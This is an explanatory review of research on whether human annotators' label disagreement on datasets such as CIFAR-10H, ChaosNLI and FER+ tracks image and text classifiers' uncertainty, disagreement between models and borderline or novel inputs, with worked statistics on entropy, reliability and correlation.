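# Does human label disagreement track model uncertainty and borderline or novel inputs?

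## What does it mean for human disagreement to track model uncertainty?

A classifier is a machine learning model that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed set of classes. It learns from examples labeled by people, called annotators. Most datasets keep one label per example, but when researchers ask dozens of annotators to label the same example, the annotators sometimes disagree. Researchers have studied whether trained models are also uncertain about the examples annotators disagree on, and whether a model handles unfamiliar data better if it trains on all the annotators' labels.

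Much of the work on images uses CIFAR-10H, a dataset of 10,000 tiny photographs described in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019). About 51 annotators labelled each photograph, choosing among ten classes of animal and vehicle. *Scaling and Disagreements* (Uma, Almanea and Poesio, 2022) reproduces one photograph that drew 33 votes for dog, 13 for deer and 4 for horse. Its official label is deer. The animal can only have been one of these, but the picture is too poor for anyone to tell which.

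Annotators also disagree about text. In natural language inference, they read a premise and a hypothesis and decide whether the hypothesis is definitely correct given the premise (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels per item. In one item, the premise describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety with the parachute. Fifty annotators chose entailment and fifty chose neutral. Both answers are reasonable, since people under parachutes usually come down safely but nothing in the premise indicates that this person is in danger.

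### Measuring disagreement among people

An item's *label distribution* is the share of annotators who chose each class. For the deer photograph it is 66% dog, 26% deer and 8% horse. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, write it as

$$P(y = k \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[y^m = k]$$

where $M$ is the number of annotators and the bracketed term is 1 if annotator $m$ chose class $k$ for item $x$, and 0 otherwise.

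Developers can train a model on this distribution or on something simpler. A *hard label* is a single class, often the majority vote. For this photograph, the majority vote would be dog, which is wrong. A *soft label* gives every class a probability, and in research on annotator votes those probabilities are usually the label distribution.

*Human disagreement* is the spread of an item's label distribution, and the usual measure of spread is entropy:

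$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of votes for class $i$ and $K$ is the number of classes. Entropy is zero when the vote is unanimous and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 K$ bits, when votes are spread evenly over all the classes.

If 51 annotators split 34 for cat and 17 for dog, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, and the entropy is 0.92 bits. The maximum entropy with ten classes is 3.32 bits, and dividing by this maximum gives a disagreement of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. A split of 50 to 1 gives only 0.04. One careless click can produce that split, so it matters a lot whether a researcher counts every non-unanimous image as disputed or uses the entropy.

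The deer photograph has a scaled entropy of 0.36. The parachute pair has an entropy of exactly 1 bit, which is 0.63 of the maximum for three classes but only 0.30 for ten. The scaled numbers therefore work for ranking items within one dataset, but less well for comparing an image set with a text set. *Human-in-the-loop* (Hechinger, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) includes a ChaosNLI pair about an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom. Annotators judged whether she is sewing, and their votes were 34 for contradiction, 31 for neutral and 35 for entailment, which gives a scaled entropy of almost exactly 1, the maximum.

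Vote entropy measures how much annotators disagree, which can differ from how uncertain each one is. Collins and colleagues give the example of an image that every annotator thinks is 51% likely to be one class and 49% likely to be another. Each reports the likelier class, so the vote is unanimous and the entropy is zero even though everyone was close to guessing. Annotators can also disagree when each is certain. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) discusses a premise about a venue that squeezed in about forty thousand people, with the hypothesis that it doesn't hold many people. Three annotators chose entailment and two chose contradiction. People differ over how many counts as "many", so all five may have been certain of their answer.

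### Measuring uncertainty in models

For each input, a classifier outputs a probability for every class. *Predictive entropy* is the entropy of those probabilities, calculated with the same formula as before. A model that outputs 90% cat and 10% dog has a predictive entropy of 0.47 bits, or 0.14 when divided by the ten-class maximum.

High predictive entropy can have two causes, which call for different remedies. *Aleatoric uncertainty* would remain even with unlimited training data, because the same input can carry different labels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a partly hidden handwritten number that could equally well be 41 or 11. *Epistemic uncertainty* is the part that more data or knowledge would remove. The textbook gives the example of a self-driving car trained mostly on daylight video and then used at night,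 where labeled night footage would help.

The same textbook uses disputed CIFAR-10H images to illustrate aleatoric uncertainty. The people who photographed the ship or the deer could probably see what it was, but shrinking the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels made them ambiguous. "Would remain with unlimited data" therefore means unlimited data of the same kind, in this case more low-resolution images, since a sharper photograph would resolve the ambiguity.

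Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, think human disagreement about everyday photographs mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty, since annotators already know what cars and airplanes look like. But they note that vote entropy measures only total uncertainty and can't separate the aleatoric part from the epistemic part. Their assumption is plausible for such photographs, but less so for tasks where annotators lack knowledge or read the instructions differently. If it holds, human disagreement need not point to gaps in a model's training, and whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

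A single model's output doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty either, so researchers often train several. *Between-model disagreement* is how much the predictions of separately trained, similarly accurate models differ on one input. For example, five of eight models might predict deer and the other three horse. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) calls this predictive multiplicity, and one of its measures is the entropy of the predicted labels across models.

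Disagreement between models differs from predictive entropy. Suppose eight models classify a blurry photo of a pet. If all eight output 50% cat and 50% dog, each has high predictive entropy, but they agree completely. If four output 99% cat and the other four output 99% dog, each has very low predictive entropy, but the group is divided. The average output is an even split in both cases, even though the models disagree only in the second. Researchers can split the entropy of that average into the models' average individual entropy and the disagreement between them. Mucsányi and colleagues interpret such disagreement as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, reasoning that the training data allowed more than one answer.

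A training procedure is *underspecified* when it can produce many models that fit the training and validation data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. For instance, two image classifiers might have the same test accuracy although one relies on the shape of an animal and the other on the grass behind it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that changing the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets a model's starting point, could change how the model behaved on harder tests without changing its test score.

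Those differences appear under *distribution shift*, when the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. Peterson and colleagues built such a test set by keeping the class names of CIFAR-10 (the source of CIFAR-10H's images) but labeling zebras as "horse" and ibexes and gazelles as "deer".

### Borderline, atypical and out-of-distribution inputs

People call an input "hard" or "unusual" for largely unrelated reasons. A *borderline* input lies close to the boundary between two classes, so both labels are defensible. *Capturing human categorization of natural images* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) reports that CIFAR-10H has a reasonable number of borderline images, though people largely agree on most of the dataset. Annotators most often confuse cats and dogs, horses and deer, and automobiles and trucks.

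An *atypical* input comes from the training distribution but resembles few training examples. A hairless cat photographed from above would be atypical, yet every annotator might still label it a cat. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is of a kind that was absent or nearly absent from the training data, such as a zebra shown to a classifier trained only on horses.

Borderline inputs need not be rare. In a collection of tiny images, pets that could be cats or dogs may be fairly common, and a model can see enough of them to learn that the right output is an even split. More data would make that split more exact but wouldn't remove it. More data would help with the hairless cat and the zebra, and people may not disagree about them at all. The categories do overlap, since a blurry night photograph of a fox is plausibly both borderline and OOD for a model trained on daylight pictures of cats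 and dogs. Separately trained models may also draw the boundary in slightly different places, and so give different answers on inputs near it, even ones that the training data covered well.

### Reading a correlation

Studies of whether human disagreement "tracks" model uncertainty usually compute both quantities for every item and report the correlation between them. The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the two values, plotted against each other, follow a straight line. It is 1 if all the points lie on a rising line, −1 if they all lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relation. The *rank correlation* (commonly Spearman's) replaces each value with its rank, so it measures only whether items with more human disagreement also tend to have more model uncertainty.

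The choice between rank and Pearson correlation matters because neural networks are often very confident, so most of their entropies are close to zero. For example, five hypothetical images might have human disagreement of 0, 0.04, 0.10, 0.28 and 0.36, and model entropies of 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.01 and 0.60. The images have the same order on both measures, so the rank correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is only 0.74, because the last image's entropy is far above the line that fits the other four.

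Mendes and colleagues use Pearson correlation, while Singh and Pakrashi use Spearman correlation, so their figures aren't directly interchangeable. In the first study, a standard network's uncertainty had a Pearson correlation of 0.22 with human disagreement on CIFAR-10H. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so a straight-line fit on the model's uncertainty would account for roughly 5% of the variation in human disagreement. Either kind of correlation will be lower if a model is confident about disputed images or unsure about images on which everyone agrees, so neither shows which mismatch is present.

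### Four separate claims

"Human disagreement tracks model uncertainty" can mean at least four things:

1. Models are unsure where people disagree. On items with high vote entropy, a typical model's predictive entropy is high too.
2. Separately trained models diverge where people disagree. Models with similar test accuracy give different answers on the disputed items.
3. The disputed items are borderline, rare or novel. (This is really three claims, since an item can be any one of these without the others.)
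4. Training on the votes improves behavior under distribution shift, compared with training on hard labels.

Singh and Pakrashi hypothesize that the images that divide annotators should be the ones with low model confidence, high entropy or conflicting predictions. This combines uncertainty within each model with disagreement between models, and the blurry pet shows why they are better kept separate. If all eight models give both labels equal probability, each model is uncertain where people disagree, but their predictions are the same. If four models confidently predict one label and four confidently predict the other, their predictions conflict even though no single model is uncertain.

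Neither of these claims shows what kind of item is in dispute. Models might be unsure about disputed photographs because the photographs are blurry rather than rare. Models might also disagree about a zebra that no annotator finds difficult, in which case disagreement between models would be a fair guide to novelty, but human disagreement would be a poor one.

Peterson and colleagues argue that a hard label is the best possible training target only if every other class has zero probability for that image, which is plainly false for some images. A model trained on human votes should therefore estimate the true probabilities better, and they predicted that the benefit would grow as test data moved further from the training data. That prediction could be right even if every disputed training image were an ordinary borderline case rather than an unfamiliar one. Votes that split between cat and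 dog, but rarely between cat and truck, show which classes resemble each other, and that might help the model with unfamiliar images.

This question matters in practice because of how developers test models. The standard method is to hold back a random part of the data, train on the rest, and score the model on the held-back part. As D'Amour and colleagues explain, a good score supports a claim about average performance on future data from the same source. It doesn't show which of many models that score equally well the training produced, or how that model will behave on other data. Finding out normally requires training several models or building special tests for each kind of change in the data.

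Annotator votes could be a much cheaper source of warning. Peterson and colleagues point out that dataset builders often collect several labels per item anyway, then work to reconcile them. If annotators disagreed on the inputs for which training has not fixed a model's behavior, developers could use the votes to find, before deployment, where the model might fail despite a good test score. They could then collect more data of that kind or send similar inputs to a person. But if disagreement marks only contested answers, buying more labels for the disputed items will mostly give a more precise estimate of the same split. The model may already handle those items as well as possible, while the inputs that will cause trouble later are among those everybody agreed on.

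## Is disagreement a property of the item or noise in the labeling?

Annotator disagreement can only work as a warning if a new group of annotators would split on the same items. If the dissent on a photograph came from a few careless clicks, a model's uncertainty would have no reason to match it. Large splits are reproducible, but small amounts of dissent are much less reliable. Even a reproducible split may have more to do with the instructions than with the item.

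### How researchers collected the votes

For CIFAR-10H, Peterson and colleagues recruited 2,571 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person sorted 200 images, 20 from each class, by clicking one of ten labels around the picture. The researchers shuffled the label positions between participants so that a habit of clicking in one corner wouldn't favor one class. Every 20 images, they inserted an obvious one as an attention check, and dropped the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these right. That left 511,400 judgments, between 47 and 63 for each of the 10,000 images.

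CIFAR-10H uses images from CIFAR-10 partly because their low resolution makes people disagree. Fifty votes per image would have shown little variation if the photographs had been sharp and the objects clearly different. The amount of disagreement also depends on how the labelers are screened. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), which compares CIFAR-10H with another set of human labels for CIFAR images, argues that CIFAR-10H's controls deliberately kept human error low in order to study the benefits of human uncertainty.

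*Is one annotation enough?* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2022) compared ten image sets with several annotations per image. On average, 95.4% of the votes for a CIFAR-10H image agree with the majority, but among images with the official label "cat", the share of people who chose "cat" ranges from 4% to 100%. Agreement was only 65.3% in a set of photographs of pigs' tails that trained workers graded for injury.

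ChaosNLI has 100 votes for each of 4,645 items. Nie and colleagues took 1,514 items from SNLI, whose premises are image captions, and 1,599 from MNLI, which covers a wider range of writing and speech. The other 1,532 come from αNLI, a two-option task in which annotators choose the event that better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end. Screening was stricter than for CIFAR-10H. About 40% of candidates for the SNLI and MNLI work failed an entry test of five easy items. Those who passed went through a training round. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden test with a known answer, and the researchers blocked anyone who scored below 75% on these tests or missed four in a row.

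For the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues kept only the items on which exactly three of the five original labels agreed, about 15% of the development items in each source. They also collected 50 new labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which all five original labels agreed. Those items had an average entropy of 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI items in ChaosNLI. ChaosNLI is therefore good for studying degrees of disagreement, but its SNLI and MNLI parts overstate how common disagreement is.

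Other datasets have far fewer votes. FER+ contains about 35,700 small grayscale photographs of faces, and Singh and Pakrashi report that 3 to 10 people assigned each face to one of eight expressions, such as fear or contempt. ImageNet-ReaL and ImageNet-16H reuse photographs from the much larger ImageNet collection. For ImageNet-ReaL, five people judged whether each candidate label fitted a photograph, and the published result is a set of acceptable labels rather than a vote split. ImageNet-16H has about six votes per image, on photographs distorted with varying amounts of noise.

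### Would a new crowd split the same way?

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether competing answers to the same item reappear in fresh ratings. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five inference datasets. For each pair, fifty people used a slider to rate how likely the hypothesis was given the premise. After removing unreliable raters and unusable pairs, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They rescaled each person's ratings so that a habit of using only the ends of the slider wouldn't count as disagreement.

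They reasoned that if raters differ only through random error, the ratings for one pair should form a single bell curve around the true answer. A hard pair would have a wider curve, but still only one peak. For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, a single bell curve and a mixture that could use several. Then they checked which model better predicted the ten ratings they had set aside. In 20% of pairs, the mixture included a second curve with more than a fifth of the weight, and where the two models differed, the mixture usually predicted better. In one such pair, the answer depended on whether swatting something has to be forceful. Most pairs had a single peak, so this is evidence of competing answers on a substantial minority of items.

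Nie and colleagues ran a more direct test. They drew 200 items at random from each of the three parts of ChaosNLI and collected 100 more votes per item from people who had not worked on the first round. To compare the two label distributions they used the *Jensen-Shannon distance*:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{m_i}$$

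Here $p$ and $q$ are the two distributions and $m$ is their average. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. Comparing each crowd with the average keeps the result finite even when one crowd gives a class no votes. The distance is 0 for identical distributions. With natural logarithms, a 50–50 vote and a 60–40 vote are 0.07 apart.

The average distance between the two crowds was 0.042 for αNLI, 0.061 for SNLI and 0.070 for MNLI. Two samples of 100 votes from the same population would also differ a little by chance. The squared distance between two such samples averages roughly $(K-1)/(4n)$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $n$ the number of votes in each sample. That gives typical distances of about 0.04 for two classes and 0.06 for three. The two crowds therefore differed hardly more than two samples from a single crowd would.

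The majority label was less stable than the distribution. The second crowd's majority label matched the first crowd's on 97% of the αNLI items, 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items. About one MNLI item in seven would get a different majority label from a different 100 people. When a vote is nearly even, a few people can change the majority label but barely change the distribution.

However, both crowds used the same interface and instructions, so anything in that setup that made the first crowd disagree would have made the second disagree in the same way. Reproducibility rules out chance and scattered carelessness as the main explanation, but it doesn't show that both answers are defensible.

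### Slips, unclear instructions and forced choices

Occasional careless errors still matter for CIFAR-10H, where most of the dissent is small. Singh and Pakrashi report that annotators were unanimous on only 35.7% of the images. If every image were perfectly clear and each annotator clicked the wrong label 2% of the time, the chance that all 51 annotators agreed would be $0.98^{51}$, or about 36%. That error rate could therefore account for the whole share of non-unanimous images. It could not explain the large splits, because almost no image would get ten dissenting votes, and the deer photograph had 17 votes against the majority. Dissent from a third of the annotators is therefore strong evidence that an image is ambiguous, whereas a single dissenting vote is weak evidence.

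For text, Jiang and de Marneffe looked for the causes of disagreement by reading 450 items from ChaosNLI and 60 from MNLI. They sorted the causes into ten categories in three groups: uncertainty in the meaning of the sentences, gaps in the instructions, and annotators' habits. The table paraphrases some of their examples.

| Group | Item | Entailment / neutral / contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence meaning | Sir James nods when someone calls something absurd. Does he think it is absurd? | 63 / 35 / 2 |
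| Sentence meaning | Technological advances come in waves. Do advances in electronics? | 82 / 17 / 1 |
| Gaps in instructions | Nur Jahan's father was the Mughal prime minister. Was her husband? | 24 / 45 / 31 |
| Gaps in instructions | The premise is "Where is art?" and the hypothesis is "What is the place of virtue?" | 1 / 59 / 40 |
| Annotators' habits | Townsfolk make something sound convincing. Do they find it convincing? | 68 / 27 / 5 |

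The most common cause of disagreement was a hypothesis that is likely but not certain, as in the Sir James example. It accounted for 29% of the items in the main round of their analysis, and words with several possible meanings accounted for another 17%. Items with a recognizable cause didn't always split the annotators. When a hypothesis added only that a report was the source of a statistic, 97 of 100 annotators still chose entailment.

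Jiang and de Marneffe point out that similar vote splits can have different meanings. In the Sir James item, every annotator may have roughly the same degree of belief that he agrees, and the 63–35 split may reflect that shared belief. In other items, the answer depends on an assumption that the text leaves open, such as which moment the hypothesis refers to. Annotators who make different assumptions can each be certain of their answers, and the vote then measures how many annotators made each assumption.

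The pair of questions about art and virtue poses a different problem, because a question is neither true nor false and the instructions therefore define no correct label for it. A second crowd might well produce a similar 59–40 split, perhaps because annotators fall back on similar rules of thumb. The disagreement would then be reproducible but uninformative about what either question means.

Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, argue on these grounds that researchers should treat the groups differently. They consider ambiguity in the text the most reliable sign that several readings are legitimate, and they think better instructions could resolve most disagreements that come from gaps. They regard habits as a mixed case because accepting a small, harmless addition is a reasonable way to read, but choosing entailment because the two sentences share many words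 is probably a mistake. They also say that no established method can yet separate these causes, so the entropy of a vote doesn't distinguish between them.

Missing context is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters single words, full sentences or whole paragraphs, and raters disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Fatigue could account for some of the increase, since longer texts are more tiring to read. But their measure of competing peaks in the ratings, which fatigue should affect less, also rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, and it stayed about level for paragraphs.

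Forced-choice labels also don't record how sure each annotator was. CIFAR-10H annotators had to choose one of ten classes, and ChaosNLI annotators who felt uncertain were told to pick the best category anyway, so an unsure annotator and a sure one can cast the same vote. It is hard to tell from the votes how often this happens, but a smaller project gives some idea. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) let annotators answer "I don't know" and collected 331 such answers, alongside 1,933 ordinary labels with explanations.

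### Separating mistakes from legitimate differences

The main purpose of VariErr NLI was to find out how much disagreement is error. Four annotators labeled 500 items from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. They could choose more than one label per item and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each choice. At least a month later, they saw all the anonymized explanations for each item, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if no annotator who chose it still thought their own explanation made sense.

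In one item, the premise is that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprints, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Annotators initially gave it all three labels: entailment, neutral and contradiction. On review, the annotator who had chosen entailment and the one who had chosen contradiction both rejected their own explanations. That left only neutral, and the initial disagreement was mostly due to hasty reading.

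When annotators reviewed their own explanations, they upheld 1,712 of the 1,933. Counted once per item, the labels fell from 878 to 749, or from about 1.8 per item to 1.5. Complete agreement would leave 500 labels, so self-review removed about a third of the excess. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues used the other annotators' verdicts instead, 642 labels remained, and the share of the excess removed rose to over 60%. Some disagreement remained by either standard, but how much of it counts as error depends a lot on who judges. Annotators may defend their own mistakes, and their colleagues may reject a reading merely because it is unusual.

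Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analyzed the same data with a model that divides the error in a label into three parts:

$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of item $j$, $\rho_i$ is the lasting tendency of annotator $i$, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ covers whatever happened on occasion $t$, such as fatigue. When an error was defined as a departure from the consensus label, items varied more than annotators did (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30). When it was defined as a label that its own author later rejected, annotators varied more than items (1.19 and 0.05), so whether a label was taken back depended mostly on who had given it. The annotator figures are rough because there were only four annotators.

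Chew and colleagues also found that annotators' odds of rejecting their own labels were about one-third lower on ambiguous items than on other items. If carelessness caused the disagreement on ambiguous items, annotators should have rejected more of their labels there. The result is only suggestive, because the researchers identified the ambiguous items from the annotation patterns themselves.

### Disagreement between people and doubt within a person

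Annotators who stand by their labels may still have been unsure when they chose them. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) reported an experiment that measured both. Five people judged each of 225 SNLI items originally labeled "neutral" twice, first with the written premise and later with the photograph it describes. Each time, they gave a label, an explanation and a confidence score from 1 to 6.

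With written premises, mean confidence was 5.39 on the 105 items with a unanimous vote, 4.94 on the 68 items with a 4–1 split, and 4.67 on the 39 items with a 3–2 split. With photographs, the figures were almost the same, at 5.41, 5.00 and 4.76. People were less confident about items on which they disagreed, but even on 3–2 splits they were fairly confident, averaging only about 0.7 points less on a six-point scale than on unanimous items. This fits a mixture of shared doubt and confident differences of opinion. The averages don't show how much of each there was, since a 3–2 split could consist of three confident annotators and two hesitant ones. There were also only 21 annotators, most of them not native speakers of English.

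Seeing the photograph didn't clearly reduce disagreement. Vote entropy fell for 63 items and rose for 85, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. Riedler and colleagues also compared annotators' explanations for the 170 items on which the pattern of disagreement changed. In 157 of 850 comparisons, an annotator kept the same label but gave a different reason. The same vote can therefore reflect different interpretations as well as different levels of confidence.

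Comparing annotators with a model is complicated because researchers usually compare the spread of opinion in a group with predictive entropy, which looks like a measure of one person's doubt. A model that outputs 60% entailment and 40% neutral may match a crowd's label distribution exactly, even if no individual annotator was 60% sure of entailment.

### How few votes weaken a correlation

Even when an item has a stable label distribution, researchers only see a sample of votes from it. The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variation across items that reflects real differences between the items rather than sampling noise. Noise in either of two scores pulls the correlation between them toward zero. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the standard formula for this effect, called attenuation:

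$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_{\text{human}} \times R_{\text{model}}}$$

Suppose the true correlation between human disagreement and model uncertainty is 0.6, the human score has a reliability of 0.5, and the model score is perfectly reliable. The observed correlation will be $0.6 \times \sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.42, which is almost a third lower than the true correlation.

Researchers can estimate the reliability of human ratings by randomly splitting each item's votes in half, computing a score from each half, and correlating the two scores across items. Each half has only half the votes, so they adjust the correlation $r$ upward to $2r/(1+r)$, the Spearman-Brown correction. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) applies this to image ratings. The two halves had a correlation of 0.356, which implies a reliability of 0.525. The model's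 correlation with the ratings was 0.262, or about 0.36 after correcting for noise in the ratings.

Model scores can be noisy too. A single trained network normally gives the same output for the same image every time, so its score is reliable in that sense. But if the claim is about a type of network, differences between networks of that type count as noise. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity* (2026) therefore measures model reliability as the average correlation between the predictions of ten variants.

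In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) measured how much information about human disagreement over text is lost with fewer votes. Kohli drew small samples from the 100 votes on each SNLI and MNLI item in ChaosNLI and correlated the entropy of the samples with the entropy of the full votes. If the full vote is treated as the truth, the square of that correlation approximates the reliability, and the last column is calculated from the formula.

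| Votes per item | Correlation with 100-vote entropy | Approximate reliability | A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

Three votes do so badly because they often miss the disagreement. If 80% of people would choose one label and 20% another, three random annotators will all agree 52% of the time, and the item will look undisputed. Ten annotators will all agree only 11% of the time. FER+ has at most ten votes per face, so this problem probably affects it noticeably. More annotators help only up to a point. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which studies a related measure of how polarized annotators are, reports little improvement beyond about 20 annotators per item.

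These reliabilities don't carry over directly to other datasets, because reliability also depends on how much the items really differ. The SNLI and MNLI items in ChaosNLI were all disputed to begin with, which makes them harder to rank than a mixture of clear and disputed items. In CIFAR-10H, the heavily disputed images stand out clearly, but a large share of the images have only zero, one or two dissenting votes, and their order may depend largely on annotators' slips. A rank correlation gives the order of these images as much weight as the order of the others, so noise in CIFAR-10H probably affects it more than it affects a Pearson correlation.

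The formula also corrects only for random noise. If a badly worded instruction splits every crowd the same way, the resulting score is highly reliable, and no correction will remove the effect.

Noise in the votes also can't explain every weak result, such as the correlation of 0.22 that Mendes and colleagues found on CIFAR-10H. If the true correlation were 0.6, noise in the votes alone would reduce it to 0.22 only if the human score had a reliability of about 0.13. That is lower than the reliability with three votes per item in ChaosNLI, and CIFAR-10H has about 51 votes per item, so too few votes are very unlikely to be the main reason for the weak correlation.

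## Are image classifiers unsure about the images that divide people?

Image classifiers are, on average, less certain about the images that divide annotators. But the link is weak in the two main studies, and most disputed images still get a confident prediction. The link is weak partly because a single dissenting vote counts as disagreement, and partly because the training labels do little to train a network to reproduce the votes.

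### One network at a time

Mendes and colleagues expected a strong correlation between human and model uncertainty. They tested this on CIFAR-10H, CIFAR-N (another set of human labels for CIFAR images) and ImageNet-16H. For the two CIFAR sets, they trained ResNet18, a small image network, on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest. For ImageNet-16H, they started with ResNet50, a larger network already trained on ImageNet. They trained it further on the clean photographs and tested it on the noisy versions that annotators had labeled.

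They compared six ways of estimating a network's uncertainty, training each with ten random seeds. Ordinary training minimizes cross-entropy, the standard training loss. At test time they ran each image through the network several times with random parts switched off, a technique called MC dropout, and took the entropy of the combined outputs. A deep ensemble averages several separately trained networks. Isotonic regression adjusts a trained network's confidence to match how often it is right. EUAT and CALS change the training loss, and DEUP is designed to predict only the epistemic part of the uncertainty. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each method's uncertainty estimates and human disagreement.

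| Method | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-N | ImageNet-16H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.22 | 0.003 | 0.34 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.35 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.35 |
| EUAT | 0.21 | 0.003 | 0.30 |
| CALS | 0.22 | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| DEUP | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.02 |

Mendes and colleagues conclude that human and model uncertainty are uncorrelated. That is too strong for CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H, where the correlations are small but statistically significant. The methods other than DEUP give similar results. DEUP's figures are low, as one would expect if human disagreement about photographs is mostly aleatoric, but DEUP may instead have worked badly on these images.

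ImageNet-16H has the higher correlations even though it has only about six votes per image. The noise added to its photographs probably explains this. A heavily distorted photograph is hard for both people and networks to classify, so differences in noise level alone would produce a correlation.

The CIFAR-N result is harder to explain. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, which introduced these labels, describes three per training image (Mendes and colleagues say four to six), of which about 18% are wrong. In CIFAR-10H, a single annotator differs from the reference label on only about 5% of images, according to *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022). The CIFAR-N votes are therefore fewer and less accurate. Having fewer votes can weaken a correlation. In ChaosNLI, sampling three votes per item shrank one to a bit under half its true size, which would turn 0.22 into about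 0.10. Careless labeling would lower it further, but 0.003 is close to no relation, and Mendes and colleagues don't account for it, so it seems unwise to rely much on this figure.

They also sorted the images by whether the annotators and the network had chosen the correct class, and reported no clear pattern. But on both CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H, all six methods had their lowest correlation on images that people classified correctly and the network got wrong. With ordinary training, the correlation was 0.03 and 0.08 on these images, compared with 0.21 and 0.22 where both were right. So human votes would have been almost useless for predicting how uncertain the network was about these mistakes. People may agree on most of these images, though, and a correlation is hard to detect when the votes barely vary.

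### Eight networks at once

Singh and Pakrashi used eight networks, which let them measure disagreement between models as well as each model's uncertainty. The networks come from three design families, ResNet, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3. They had already been trained on other images, and Singh and Pakrashi trained them for ten more passes through the new data, using hard labels. For CIFAR-10H, these were the official CIFAR-10 training labels, because the human votes cover only the test images. For FER+, the set of small face photographs, they were the majority votes.

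The rank correlation between a single network's uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. These ranges cover two measures of uncertainty, predictive entropy and the probability of the top class, and ignore the sign of the correlation for the second. No family of networks was clearly best. On FER+, one EfficientNet reached 0.55 and a slightly larger one only 0.42.

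Averaging predictive entropy across all eight networks helped a little. Its correlation with human disagreement was 0.36 on CIFAR-10H and 0.57 on FER+, slightly above the best single network on each dataset. Singh and Pakrashi also treated each network's prediction as a vote and took the entropy of the eight votes, which had lower correlations of 0.32 and 0.42. Eight votes give a coarse measure, and on most CIFAR-10H images all eight agreed, so the entropy was zero however much annotators disagreed. Differences between the average outputs of the three families had correlations of 0.17 and 0.47.

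Singh and Pakrashi then divided the images by whether the annotators were unanimous and whether the models were.

| Images | All eight models agree | Models split | Share on which models split |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, annotators unanimous | 3,310 | 255 | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10H, annotators divided | 5,044 | 1,391 | 21.6% |
| FER+, annotators unanimous | 815 | 186 | 18.6% |
| FER+, annotators divided | 1,195 | 1,376 | 53.5% |

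They are most concerned about the 5,044 CIFAR-10H images, just over half the test set, on which the models agreed but people didn't. A system that relied on agreement between models would decide them all automatically. Singh and Pakrashi go further and argue that model agreement doesn't separate contested images from uncontested ones.

The counts don't support that stronger claim. On CIFAR-10H, the models split three times as often on images that divided people as on the others, and the ratio on FER+ is almost the same. Model disagreement is therefore related to human disagreement, but the models all agreed on 78% of the disputed CIFAR-10H images and 46% of the disputed faces. Agreement between the models is also weak evidence that people would agree. When all eight gave the same answer for a CIFAR-10H image, annotators were still divided 60% of the time, compared with 64% for the whole test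 set.

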